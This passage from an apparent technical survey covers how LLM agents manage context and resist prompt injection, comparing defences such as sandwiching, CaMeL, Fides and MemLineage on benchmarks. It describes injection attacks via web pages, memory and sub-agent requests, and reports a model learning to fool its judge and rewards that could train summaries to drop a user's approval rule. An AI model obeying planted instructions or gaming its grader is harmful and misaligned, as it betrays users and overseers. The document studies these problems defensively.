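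Many agents also have more sources than the ranking has levels. A coding agent may get rules from the company, the project, a folder and a skill, all in messages with the same role. In *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tagged each instruction with a number and told the model which numbers take priority. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 42.7 percent of 853 tasks with up to 12 levels. GPT-5.4 passed 39.4 percent, although OpenAI had reported over 99 percent for GPT-5 on some tests with two levels.

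One missed instruction fails the whole task, so a model with an independent 87 percent chance of following each of six winning instructions would pass only 43 percent of tasks. Even so, the models handled ranks inconsistently. For five of six models, changing the numbers slightly without changing their order flipped the result on at least 8 percent of the coding tasks. The number of pairs of levels to get right also grows quickly as levels are added. The five levels in *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) make ten pairs, while twelve levels make 66.

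Since the harness assigns the ranks in this design, it can sometimes apply them too. If two files set different indentation styles, the harness can send the model only the higher-ranking rule. For conflicts that only a model can recognise, *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (Zeng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) strengthens the influence of higher-ranking text inside the model as it processes the prompt. This raised accuracy on controlled conflicts from under 18 percent to as much as 92 percent, but it requires access to the model's internals.

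### Marking untrusted text

A harness can also surround untrusted text with markers or encode it, so that the model can tell it apart from the user's words. This is called spotlighting. Another method, sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. *Kairos* (2026) compares the two on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, banking, travel and Slack environments, where attackers have planted instructions in some of the data. The table gives percentages for one of the agent models.

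| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed, no attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.3 | 87.0 |
| Spotlighting | 30.8 | 83.8 |
| Sandwiching | 14.4 | 86.3 |

Marking the text did not help this model, but repeating the request (sandwiching) halved the number of successful attacks with almost no drawback. The benefit may shrink as models improve. In Guo and colleagues' tests, sandwiching made the original GPT-5 Mini more robust. After they trained the model, such additions improved its robustness only a little and reduced its ability by more, and some made it less robust.

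Taking tools away gives stronger protection but can stop the agent from completing its tasks. AgentDojo's tool filter has a model remove the tools a task does not seem to need. In *The Same Zero* (2026), the filter lowered the attack success rate on the banking tasks from 4.3 percent to zero, but it also lowered the share of tasks the agent completed from 86.6 percent to 25.0 percent. Determined attackers have also defeated many published filters.

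### Keeping untrusted text away from the planner

CaMeL takes a different approach, which is to make sure that the model that plans the work never reads untrusted text. It builds on a pattern that Willison proposed, with one model that can act and another that can only read. Suppose the manager asks the dinner agent to find a restaurant's deposit terms and forward them:

1. The planning model sees the request and the tool descriptions. It writes a short program that opens the page, extracts the terms and sends them to the manager.
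2. The harness runs the program and stores the page's text in a variable that the planning model can't see.
3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the page and returns the terms.
4. Before each tool call, the harness checks where the values came from and whether its policies allow that use.

An instruction on the page to pay a deposit has no effect, because the program contains no payment step. The page can still supply false terms and, if the planner wrote branches, affect which one the program takes. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) explains that fixing the plan protects the control flow (which tools run and in what order) but not the data flow (the values passed to them). It also notes that this design is limited because some tasks require steps that only the untrusted text describes. For example, the planner can't write the steps in advance if the manager wants the agent to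 follow the instructions on the caterer's booking page.

Estimates of how many tasks CaMeL can complete differ widely. According to *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026), CaMeL solved 77 percent of AgentDojo tasks with provable security, compared with 84 percent for an undefended agent. In a third-party test of CaMeL reported in *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) likewise reports that CaMeL blocked 99.3 percent of attacks and completed 31.0 percent of tasks. CaMeL took 26.6 seconds per run, compared with 4.3 seconds for the paper's own system.

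One possible reason for the gap is how well the tools are documented. The planner has to write code that handles a tool's result before it has seen one, so it needs an exact description of the result's structure. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, had to add these descriptions to both of their benchmarks to get reasonable results. Even with the descriptions, CaMeL lowered success by an average of 21.6 points across five models on a set of professional tasks. The loss was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

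They also tested CaMeL on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, where it cut the average attack success rate from 12.9 to 0.2 percent, though older models account for most of that drop. Without CaMeL, attacks succeeded 36.1 percent of the time against GPT-4.1, 1.5 percent against Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5. The researchers warn that this doesn't show that GPT-5.5 is immune, since attackers who adapt have had some success against every frontier model in a large trial.

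The few attacks that got past CaMeL all succeeded when one agent handed work to another. The lead agent held a web page's text safely in a variable, but then inserted it into its request to a sub-agent, which treated the request as the user's instruction. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by splitting each request into a message, which must not contain anything from a tool, and a separate set of variables that the sub-agent's planner can't read. No attacks succeeded after that, but average task success fell by another 3.2 points.

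### Labels and how they spread

CaMeL hides all tool results from the planner, including harmless ones. Fides, a system from Microsoft, hides only what would make the context less trustworthy. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give every piece of data a label and define how labels combine. If the agent derives $y$ from $x_1, \dots, x_n$, then

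$$\ell(y) = \ell(x_1) \sqcup \ell(x_2) \sqcup \dots \sqcup \ell(x_n)$$

where $\sqcup$ chooses the least trusted of the labels. A summary of the manager's messages and nine restaurants' pages gets the label of the pages. This is true even if the summary repeats the deposit rule word for word, because nothing in the label shows which sentence came from whom.

A low trust label therefore spreads quickly. If 5 percent of items are untrusted and a summary covers 30 items chosen at random, the chance that all 30 are trusted is $0.95^{30}$, or 21 percent. Once an ordinary agent has read one web page, everything it writes afterwards is untrusted. A harness can limit this spread by summarising trusted and untrusted material separately and pinning the user's rules outside both summaries.

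Labels can also record who may read a piece of data, and combining data intersects the lists of permitted readers. If the manager and the personnel office may read the allergy list, and the manager and the restaurant may read the quote, only the manager may read a summary of both. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) points out that Fides, by design, does not track secrets that influence which step the agent takes next.

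Fides uses the labels in two checks. An action with consequences, such as a payment, may go ahead only if the decision to take it came from trusted context. Information may go only to people who are allowed to read all of its sources. To keep the context trusted, Fides stores untrusted fields in variables, as CaMeL does, and a second model can answer questions about them. The planner can ask a yes-or-no question, such as whether an email contains a meeting request. A policy may let the planner act on the answer, because an outsider can influence only one bit.

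The table shows Costa and colleagues' results on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The last four columns give the percentage of ordinary tasks completed when there was no attack.

| Agent | Successful attacks | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no checks | 152 | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary, with checks | 0 | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| Fides, no checks | 21 | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 |
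| Fides, with checks | 0 | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

The checks alone stopped every attack but halved the average completion rate, from 84 to 42 percent. Fides also hides untrusted text in variables, which raised the rate to 50 percent, 8 points above the ordinary agent with checks. With o1, a stronger model, that lead grew to 16 points. Many of the failures were intended. For instance, several banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy is meant to prevent.

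The zeros partly result from how the researchers set up the test. They labelled a field untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, but a company would have to work out which fields to distrust without seeing the attacks. They also did not count cases where planted text changed the wording of an answer but not the agent's actions. A rival restaurant could still use such text to make a comparison misleading.

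A simpler check on tool calls may be enough for some agents. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* reports that Progent, which checks each call against written rules, reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9 to 1.0 percent, while the completion rate for ordinary tasks fell only from 79.4 to 76.3 percent. Someone has to write the rules, and the rules don't track what happens to data between calls.

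### Why paraphrase makes tracking hard

In an ordinary program, a tracker can follow a value from one memory location to the next. This is harder with a language model because it rewrites its input, and any part of the prompt may have affected any part of the reply. Searching for copied text will miss paraphrases, while applying the label rule strictly will flag almost everything.

*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways a source can affect an action. Its content may appear in the action in different words. It may change the agent's decision without any of its content appearing, as when a notice about office policy leads the agent to choose another tool. Or the agent may store the text in memory and use it days later, when the original source is no longer in the record.

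Their system, NeuroTaint, examines the log after a run. It looks first for exact copies, then for overlapping wording, then for similar meaning. If it finds none of these, a model judges whether the agent would have taken the same action if the source had contained something neutral. On the researchers' own benchmark of 400 cases, half of which had a real influence, NeuroTaint found 187 of the 200 influences (recall 0.935) and raised 16 false alarms (precision 0.921). Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.928, compared with 0.522 for a baseline modelled on Fides.

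That baseline mostly checks whether a path exists from a source to an action, so this benchmark suits it poorly. NeuroTaint also runs after the agent has acted, so it can't stop a payment. Costa and colleagues mention a method that could work during a run. It identifies the few messages that mattered for a reply, then generates the reply again from only those messages. The new reply needs only their labels, because the model didn't see the other messages when generating it. This requires an additional model call.

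### Carrying labels into stored memory

Fides's labels last for one run, so if the agent saves a note about a restaurant's page and reads it a week later, the note appears to be the agent's own work. A digital signature doesn't help, because it verifies that the agent wrote the note without identifying the source of its contents.

Ouyang and Hou (2026), in *MemLineage*, store each memory with a signature, a trust level and a list of its parents, which are the items that were in context when the agent wrote it. Levels run from 0 for trusted to 3 for outside material, so a higher number means less trust. Each parent $p$ of a memory $c$ has a weight $w(p,c)$ between 0 and 1 for how much it influenced the memory. The memory's level is then

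$$\text{trust}(c) = \max_{p \in P_c} \mathbf{1}[\,w(p,c) > \tau\,] \cdot \text{trust}(p)$$

where $P_c$ is the set of parents and $\tau$ a threshold. The indicator $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 if the weight exceeds the threshold and 0 otherwise. If a note draws on the manager's message (level 0) and a restaurant's page (level 3, weight 0.5), it gets level 3 when $\tau$ is 0.3. If the page's weight is only 0.2, the note counts as trusted.

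The simplest option is to give every parent a weight of 1, which restores the strict rule. A second model can instead estimate the weights, which avoids labelling notes that barely used the page. But this is risky when the agent summarises its own summaries. If the first weight is 0.9 and each later one is 30 percent lower than the one before, the fifth is 0.22. With a threshold of 0.3, the outside label disappears at the fifth summary, even if the substance of the planted text survives. The label also disappears if the agent saves a note without recording its parents. A stricter setting refuses sensitive actions based on memories with no recorded parents, but it also blocks reminders that the user saved directly.

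In one test with real models, the agent summarised an outside company's document into memory, and a later session retrieved only the summary. Without a defence, GPT-5.3-Codex took the unwanted action in 5 of 20 runs. With MemLineage it did so in none, though the true rate could still be as high as 16 percent. Most of the paper's other results come from scripted simulations, so they are better evidence that the rules work as designed than of how often they would help.

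The most useful result for the dinner agent is from Ouyang and Hou, who check each value in an action separately instead of labelling the whole context. For a payment, the recipient and amount must come from a trusted bill or the user, whatever else is in the context. If an outside note supplied the recipient and a trusted bill contains the right one, the harness uses the bill's value instead. In 13 simulated actions with both trusted and untrusted material in the context, a rule that labels the whole context blocked all 13, while checking each value allowed 9 and blocked every value that an attacker had supplied.

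### When sources disagree about the facts

None of these labels shows whether a statement is true. In Fides, "trusted" means no outsider could have written the text, but a colleague can still be mistaken. One of Costa and colleagues' banking tasks asks the agent to change a password if it finds a suspicious transaction. Fides had hidden the transactions' subject lines because outsiders can write them. The agent judged a payment suspicious from its size alone and changed the password. The change broke no rule and counted as a success, although the agent had never read the subject lines, which were the most relevant evidence.

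*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, separates what influenced an agent's action from what supports it. For example, a false memory can cause an agent to make a booking without being a valid reason for it. Tracking systems such as NeuroTaint record influence, so even a complete log doesn't show that the agent had good reasons for its actions.

Models make different errors when sources conflict. Gemini spent a long time searching for tea because it trusted its training over what the game showed. The models in the Microsoft and Salesforce test seemed to rely too much on their own early answers, and the assistants in *STALE* often accepted a user's false assumption despite contrary evidence in their records. In Ouyang and Hou's test, GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes gave an outside document too much weight. A general instruction to believe tool results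 over prior knowledge would help with Gemini's error but worsen GPT-5.3-Codex's.

A harness should rate a source's reliability separately from its authority to give instructions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a research agent could derive a source's privilege from its publisher's reputation or its citation count. This is a sensible way to choose between two conflicting figures, but if the same rating also decides which source's instructions take priority, a respected newspaper could direct the agent. The reliability rating should also depend on the subject, since a restaurant is a better source for its own prices than for its rivals' prices.

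Provenance also helps to count evidence correctly. Suppose the restaurant's own page gives the room's capacity as 50, and three online directories give it as 40, which is too small for 46 people. Assume that one of the two figures is right, that both were equally likely beforehand, and that the restaurant's page is right 90 percent of the time and each directory 70 percent. If the directories are independent, the odds in favour of 50 are

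$$\frac{0.9/0.1}{(0.7/0.3)^3} \approx 0.71$$

which is a probability of 41 percent. If all three copied the same listing, they count as one source. The odds are then about 3.9, and the probability is 79 percent. The agent can't tell these situations apart from the text of the pages, and a summary that says "most sources give 40" makes it impossible to check. Neither probability is high enough to justify a deposit, so the agent should ask the restaurant.

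## Who decides: fixed rules, a separate manager or the agent itself

Trust labels, expiry times and pinned rules help only if something applies them at every step, whether a fixed rule in the harness, a separate model that manages the context, or the agent's own model.

| | Fixed rules | Separate manager | The agent itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it has to go on | Length, age, type and source of each message | The text of the context | The text of the context and its own reasoning about the next action |
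| What it may change | Only what the code provides for | Whatever its edit format allows, sometimes any message | Anything from one stretch of history to the entire context |
| How it learns | Developers tune it by hand or on old logs | From how well an unchanged agent does with its edits | From prompts, examples or its own success at tasks |
| How to audit it | Read the code and run it again on the log | Compare the context before and after each edit | The same, if the harness records the edits |

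### Fixed rules

Fixed rules are the default in today's harnesses. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, recommends compacting the context at a threshold while keeping the latest steps word for word. It also advises merging new events into the existing summary instead of summarizing everything again, and running the same compaction routine if a request turns out to be too long. ContextPipe's pressure thresholds are a more elaborate example of fixed rules.

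The main argument for rules is that they are predictable. A rule that depends only on the length, age and type of messages always produces the same context from the same history. After an incident, a developer can run the rule on the stored log to see exactly what was in the model's context at any step. The developer can also test a changed rule on many old logs before releasing it, and can sometimes prove from the code that it never removes a pinned instruction. A rule is less predictable if it calls a model to write a summary. It still fixes when the summary is written and what it covers, but the wording can differ each time, so the harness has to store every summary.

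The main argument against fixed rules is that a token count does not indicate what the agent is doing. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent had to establish four facts to identify a mushroom. Scheduled summaries erased facts it had already verified, and it guessed wrong. The researchers also tracked a small model's answers to competition mathematics problems across 12 scheduled summaries. After a summary, the answer changed from wrong to right 1,486 times and from right to wrong 1,009 times. Skipping the summary whenever the current answer was right would have raised accuracy from 41.4 to 52.9 percent. No real harness can detect when the answer is right, so this only indicates how much timing can matter.

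### A second model that edits the context

CarryOn's selector is a separate manager with a narrow job, choosing which old evidence to show. AdaCoM, the system that Yi and colleagues describe, can edit almost anything. After every step, a small model (Qwen3-4B) reads the agent's current context, in which each message has a number, and returns a list of edits. Each edit contains:

- the numbers of one or more consecutive messages
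- the text that replaces them, which can be empty to delete them
- the role of the resulting message (system, user or assistant)
- a short justification, which the harness removes before the agent reads the context

An empty list leaves the context unchanged. AdaCoM edits the context before the agent reads its newest tool result. In one case the researchers traced, it often deleted or paraphrased a result in the same round it arrived, so the agent never saw the original.

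The freedom to choose roles conflicts with trust levels. AdaCoM's prompt recommends the user role for text that deserves more of the agent's attention. A restaurant's line about paying the deposit at once could therefore reappear as a user message, and the dinner agent could not tell it from the office manager's words.

Yi and colleagues first trained the small model on example edits by larger models, then with reinforcement learning. For each question, the unchanged agent made eight attempts with edits from the model in training, and the training made the edits from better attempts more likely. The score for the edit at step $t$ of attempt $i$ is, before a final rescaling,

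$$A_{i,t} = \frac{R_i - \mu_R}{\sigma_R} + 0.1 \cdot \frac{Q_{i,t} - \mu_Q}{\sigma_Q}$$

$R_i$ is the score of the agent's final answer, which all edits in the attempt share. $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are means and standard deviations over the eight attempts. $Q_{i,t}$ is the sum of smaller rewards and penalties for the individual edit. An edit loses 0.8 if it leaves the context over the length limit and 0.5 if its format is invalid. It loses 0.4 if the agent then repeats its last tool call exactly, which suggests that the edit removed something useful. It gains 0.3 or 0.6 if the agent's next search finds a document that the benchmark marks as important. Without the $Q$ term, accuracy fell by 1.8 points with one agent and 3.3 with another.

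The table shows the percentage of correct answers on 150 BrowseComp-Plus questions, averaged over three runs. "Own pruning" gives the agent a tool for summarizing and removing old messages. "Trained summaries" is a version of AdaCoM that can only summarize. The last column gives the average length of the context after an edit.

| Agent | Full history | Own pruning | Trained summaries | AdaCoM, untrained | AdaCoM | Tokens kept |
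|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17.8 | 16.7 | 25.1 | 17.6 | 26.2 | 1,900 |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 18.6 | 16.9 | 33.8 | 28.0 | 36.2 | 3,400 |
| Qwen3-Max | 27.8 | 37.3 | 32.2 | 21.1 | 36.7 | 5,200 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 32.6 | 32.0 | 26.4 | 21.3 | 35.3 | 7,000 |

AdaCoM helped all four agents, though GLM only a little. On a second benchmark, of research reports based on Wikipedia, it raised Kimi's score from 55.0 to 60.0 and DeepSeek's from 47.5 to 58.1. Much of Kimi's gain on the search questions came from repeating fewer tool calls. With the full history, an average of 42.6 percent of its tool calls per question repeated earlier ones.

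### Fuller context for stronger agents

AdaCoM learned to leave more text in context for agents that did better with their full history. For GLM and Qwen, it kept raw tool results for many steps and occasionally cleared several at once. For DeepSeek and Kimi, it condensed the context almost every round. The advantage of free editing over trained summaries also grows down the table, from 1.1 points for DeepSeek to 8.9 for GLM, which did better with its full history than with summaries. Yi and colleagues call this a trade-off between fidelity and reliability. Raw text preserves details, but beyond a certain length it makes an agent's reasoning worse, and that length is shorter for weaker agents.

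This fits the smaller losses that newer models show on long inputs, but the evidence is limited. Four agents would fall into this order by chance one time in 24, and the two weakest scored almost the same. Seven thousand tokens is also a very short context for current coding agents. The researchers did not extensively test newer and stronger commercial models because a 4-billion-parameter editor might remove evidence that those agents could have used.

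A manager trained for one agent often works for another. The researchers tested the four trained managers on eight agents, four of which were not used in training. In 23 of the 28 pairings of an agent with another agent's manager, the agent did better than with its full history, and the average relative gain was 22 percent. Managers usually worked best for agents about as strong as the one they had trained with. DeepSeek gained little from Kimi's manager, which records a detailed search history, because DeepSeek does better with a few key findings and document numbers. Qwen's manager writes notes in the style of a report, and Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to answer in the same style and stop searching. GLM gained little from the other managers because they cut too much.

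AdaCoM needs an extra model call at every step, and its edits undo much of the saving from the prefix cache. Yi and colleagues suggest calling it only every few rounds or near a length limit, which would bring back a fixed rule for when it runs. They tested AdaCoM only on search and research tasks, so it is unclear how well it would work for coding agents.

### Giving untrained agents the tools

An agent that manages its own context needs no second model and has access to its own plans. *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context* (Devoto, Vem and colleagues, 2026) tested whether current models can do this. The harness let the model replace any range of past events with its own summary and retrieve the originals by number. In the comparison condition, the harness summarized the history when it reached 80 percent of the budget and kept the ten latest events.

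On 90 questions about US government finances, with a budget of 32,000 tokens, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 21 percent under the harness's rule and 56 percent when it managed its own context. With 64,000 tokens, Kimi K3's score rose from 52 to 57 percent when it managed its own context, and it used 11 percent fewer input tokens. The gains shrank as the budget grew and were much smaller on machine-learning tasks. GPT-6.1 Sol's gain may be partly due to a weak rule, since ten long documents can fill most of a small budget.

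Claude Opus 5.5 edited its context in only 4 percent of tasks, compared with 42 to 53 percent for the other three models. When the harness warned it that space was running out, it mostly stopped and answered. The timing of compaction also depended heavily on the prompt, which by default told the models to consider compacting only at 85 percent of the budget. Without this instruction, Kimi first compacted at 29 percent of a 128,000-token budget instead of 84 percent. With the instruction removed, Kimi and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored about 8 points below the harness's rule at budgets of that size and above.

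SelfCompact, by Li, Zhang and colleagues, gives the model a short list of written criteria for when to compress its context. At regular intervals, the harness prompts the model to choose between compressing and continuing. The criteria favour compressing when a subtask is finished or the search is converging, and continuing when the model is in the middle of a derivation or stuck. The model has to quote evidence from its history for its choice. The table gives averages over three search benchmarks with GLM-4.7-Flash, a small open model.

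| Method | Correct answers | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|
| No compaction | 36.6% | $0.13 |
| Summary at 30 percent of the window | 41.5% | $0.05 |
| Model decides, no criteria | 41.0% | Not given |
| SelfCompact | 46.4% | $0.07 |

Without the criteria, the model's own timing was no better than the fixed threshold. SelfCompact costs much less than no compaction, but for two of the three models tested it costs slightly more than the fixed threshold. Developers can also read and change its written policy.

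### Training the agent to compact

Other developers train the agent itself. *Training Composer for longer horizons*, by Cassano and Rush, describes how Cursor does this for Composer, its coding model. A fixed token count still triggers each summary, but the model learns what to write. One training attempt can include several summaries, and the reward for the final result applies to every token the model writes, including the summaries. After this training, the instruction can be little more than a request to summarize the conversation. On Cursor's own benchmark, the trained summaries averaged about 1,000 tokens, compared with over 5,000 for a carefully prompted baseline, and halved the loss from compaction.

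In Context-Folding, the agent also learns which parts of its context to remove. *Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the agent two actions. "Branch" starts a subtask, and "return" ends it with a message. The harness then removes everything between the two and keeps the message. This resembles a sub-agent, but the branch starts with the main agent's context, so the dinner agent would not need to pass on the new headcount. The return message can still leave out details.

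Rewarding only the final result did not teach this well. The agents did long searches in the main thread, or finished a subtask and carried on in the same branch. The researchers therefore added penalties for filling more than half the window with the main thread, for straying from a branch's subtask and for failed tool calls. All agents in the table use the same 36-billion-parameter model after reinforcement learning. The scores are percentages of tasks solved.

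| Agent | Context window | BrowseComp-Plus | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 327,000 | 54.0 | 57.4 |
| Summary whenever the window is full | 32,000 | 52.7 | 55.0 |
| Folding, rewarded for results only | 32,000 | 56.7 | 56.4 |
| Folding, with the added penalties | 32,000 | 62.0 | 58.0 |

More than half of folding's 9.3-point lead over summaries on the search questions came from the penalties. Without them, the lead was 4.0 points, or six of 150 questions. On software issues, folding was about as accurate as keeping the full history, but it needed only a tenth of the window.

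*AgentFold* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) has the agent decide at every step how much of its history to summarize. The agent writes a summary and gives the range of steps it covers. It can summarize just the latest step or merge that step with earlier summaries, for instance when five steps have established that a candidate doesn't fit. The agent's context reached only about 7,000 tokens after 100 steps. The step ranges also let an auditor see which part of the log each summary replaced.

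Shao, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Context Language Models*, let the agent edit its context almost without limits, as a file, using ordinary shell commands. Without any training, agents wrote loops to delete useless search results, kept a scoreboard of their sub-agents and invented a new message role for private notes. After reinforcement learning, a 9-billion-parameter model scored 42.5 percent on BrowseComp-Plus. An agent with plain summaries and the same training scored 0.4 points lower and used considerably more computation.

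### ACM: marking missing and needless management

ACM gives the agent one tool to compress its recent history and another to query the archived originals. Li, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *ACM*, trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model to time these calls, using a much larger Qwen model as the teacher:

1. The small model attempts a task without the two tools. The teacher, which knows the correct answer, finds the points where compressing would have helped, such as a loop of similar searches, and inserts a call there.
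2. The small model attempts a task with the tools. The teacher finds calls that were premature or unnecessary and replaces them with something more useful, such as opening a document or giving the answer.
3. The small model continues from each corrected point.
4. Training moves its next-token probabilities towards the teacher's over the whole attempt.

Filters check that the teacher's explanations do not give away the answer. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed.

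| Small model with | BrowseComp-Plus | DeepSearchQA | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 57.0 | 36.7 | 48.9 |
| Summaries at a threshold (ACON) | 61.4 | 38.0 | 48.0 |
| ACM's tools, untrained | 63.5 | 40.5 | 50.8 |
| ACM's tools, trained on GPT-5.5's attempts | 62.3 | 38.1 | 54.2 |
| ACM's tools, trained on the marked attempts | 72.7 | 42.5 | 53.0 |

GPT-5.5's successful attempts were poor training data for this skill because GPT-5.5 almost never used the two tools. On software issues, though, they helped more than the marked attempts did. The score on DeepSearchQA, which was not used in training, rose by only 2 points.

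It is unclear how much of the 9-point gain on BrowseComp-Plus comes from better context management. The small model learned from the teacher's probabilities for all of its text, including searches and answers, so it may also have become better at searching. The comparison lacks a version trained with the same teacher but not on context management. Scores from different papers are not comparable enough to settle the question, since the same small model scored 57.0 percent on this benchmark here with its full history and 28.8 percent in Shao, Shen and colleagues' set-up before training.

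### MEMENTO: compaction compared with folding

In *MEMENTO*, Zhang, Hwang and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to answer questions about whole books of up to 2.5 million tokens, with at most 20,000 tokens in context at any time. The agent searches the book and can write notes at any time on its findings, mistakes and next steps. When the window is full, *compaction* starts a new one with only the task and the notes. *Folding* does the same but also keeps everything since the latest note, so it differs from the branches in Context-Folding.

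The model answered 66.3 percent of the questions correctly with folding and 65.4 percent with compaction, and folding used 5 percent fewer tokens. With about 4,700 questions, the 0.9-point lead could be due to chance. The result is mildly encouraging for folding because the model had trained only with compaction.

The training reward for an attempt is

$$R = \lambda_F F + F\left(Y + \lambda_M M + \lambda_C\left[1 - (Y - p)^2\right]\right)$$

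$F$, $M$ and $Y$ are each 0 or 1. $F$ is 1 if the answer has the right format and shows no sign of gaming the judge, $M$ is 1 if the notes are valid, and $Y$ is 1 if the answer is correct. The last term rewards the agent when its stated confidence $p$ matches the outcome, and the $\lambda$s are weights. Notes are valid if they appear in every window except the last, there are fewer than five of them, they follow some new work, and they differ from each other. $M$ does not measure whether the notes are useful.

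The untrained model wrote valid notes in only about 6 percent of attempts. With reinforcement learning alone, it almost stopped compacting within 20 training steps because it had so few good examples to reinforce, and it reached 57.5 percent. The version that reached 66.3 percent had first learned from about 6,000 attempts by a larger model, GLM-5.3. The researchers added notes to those attempts after GLM-5.3 had completed them.

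With retries after unsure answers, MEMENTO reached 67.8 percent for $48 over the whole test. GLM-5.3 reached 69.3 percent in the same harness for $448, and 74.3 percent for $1,270 with the whole book in its context. GPT-5.5 never wrote a note in the harness and scored only 13.1 percent, mostly because just 21 percent of its attempts ended in the required format.

### Whether a task reward protects the rules

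The rule "Ask before paying any deposit" slows the dinner agent down and never helps it book a table. Suppose a developer trains the agent on eight attempts at the booking, scoring 1 for a booked table and 0 otherwise. In four attempts the summary keeps the rule, and one of these scores 0 because the agent runs out of steps while waiting for approval. In the other four the summary loses the rule, and the agent pays at once and books the table. The mean score $\mu$ is 0.875 and the standard deviation $\sigma$ is 0.33. Under the usual formula, $(R - \mu)/\sigma$, where $R$ is an attempt's score, attempts that kept the rule average $-0.38$ and attempts that lost it average $+0.38$. Training would unintentionally make the summary more likely to lose the rule.

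If the developer instead scores unapproved payments as 0, the two averages become $+0.77$ and $-0.77$, and training favours keeping the rule. If every attempt earns a 1, the task score gives no push either way, and secondary rewards decide. Shao, Shen and colleagues add one for efficiency. With $c_i$ as the computation used by a successful attempt and $\bar c$ the average over successful attempts, it is

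$$\frac{\bar c - c_i}{\bar c}$$

limited to the range from $-1$ to $1$. This would favour the attempts that skip the approval step. The researchers did anticipate a related problem. They chose not to reward the number of edits or the amount of text removed, because the model could then collect reward by deleting important information.

The reward formulas of AdaCoM, Context-Folding and MEMENTO contain no term for keeping a standing instruction. AdaCoM's prompt does include an instruction to preserve the original task description, which would cover rules in the first message.

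The measurements so far mostly concern limits that the agent must respect to succeed. AdaCoM learned, without being prompted, to keep a list of the task's requirements, and agents then settled less often for answers that met only some of them. One of Composer's summaries includes a warning not to strip the symbol table from the finished program, because the program would no longer start. In both cases, losing the limit makes the task fail, so rewarding results also encourages keeping the limit.

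Salle and colleagues found that summaries of real coding sessions lost instructions on how to work far more often than feature requests. Training that rewards results could explain this, but so could a summary prompt that focuses on what comes next. Other work gives better evidence that rewards change how models manage context in unintended ways. MEMENTO's model stopped compacting, and in early experiments it often learned to fool the judge that graded its answers. Devoto and colleagues suggest that Kimi K3 compacts too early partly because its training penalized long attempts.

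The tests of AdaCoM, ACM, MEMENTO and Context-Folding score answers, reports or working code, and finishing those tasks rarely requires breaking a user's rule. They therefore can't show whether penalizing violations makes a manager keep more of the user's rules in its summaries. A direct test would train the same manager twice on tasks with such rules, once with a penalty for violations and once without, and count how many rules remain in each version's summaries.

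### What a learned policy can guarantee

The argument for learned policies is that they fit the agent and the task better. Most of the comparisons above support this for search tasks with tight budgets, but the advantage is small or absent for software issues or when the window is large. Learned policies can also be hard to predict, as Kimi's response to one sentence about timing shows.

If the harness stores every edit with its replacement text, an auditor can still reconstruct what the agent saw at any step without running the model again. Establishing what a learned policy will do next time is much harder. Even if the policy loses no rules in 300 tests, its true loss rate could still be 1 percent, and the result may not hold after the next round of training. AdaCoM's justifications and AgentFold's explanations make edits easier to review, but a model's stated reason may not be what caused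 the edit.

Devoto and colleagues and Shao, Shen and colleagues both reuse the stored states of the unchanged text that follows an edit, which an ordinary prefix cache cannot do. This reduced computation by up to 15 percent in one test and by 35 percent in the other. But it also makes audits harder, because those states were computed while the deleted text was still in the prompt, so that text can still influence the model after it is gone from the visible context. Shao and colleagues note that this can preserve useful information. After removing a planted instruction or a false goal, though, a harness should process the later text again.

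Breunig says context engineering means knowing when to be deterministic and when to be probabilistic, and one system can combine both. In *Editing as Language* (2026), the agent learns to manage its own context, but only through three commands, which drop, rewrite or append a numbered block of text. A program checks the block numbers and the agent's permissions before carrying out any command, and each set of edits comes with a one-sentence reason. The commands do not stay in the context, so the harness would have to log them separately for an audit.

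The dinner agent's harness could use the same kind of check to reject any edit that changes the blocks holding the deposit rule and the budget, or that turns a restaurant's text into a user message. The model could decide how to shorten the nine restaurants' pages, which the agent can reopen.
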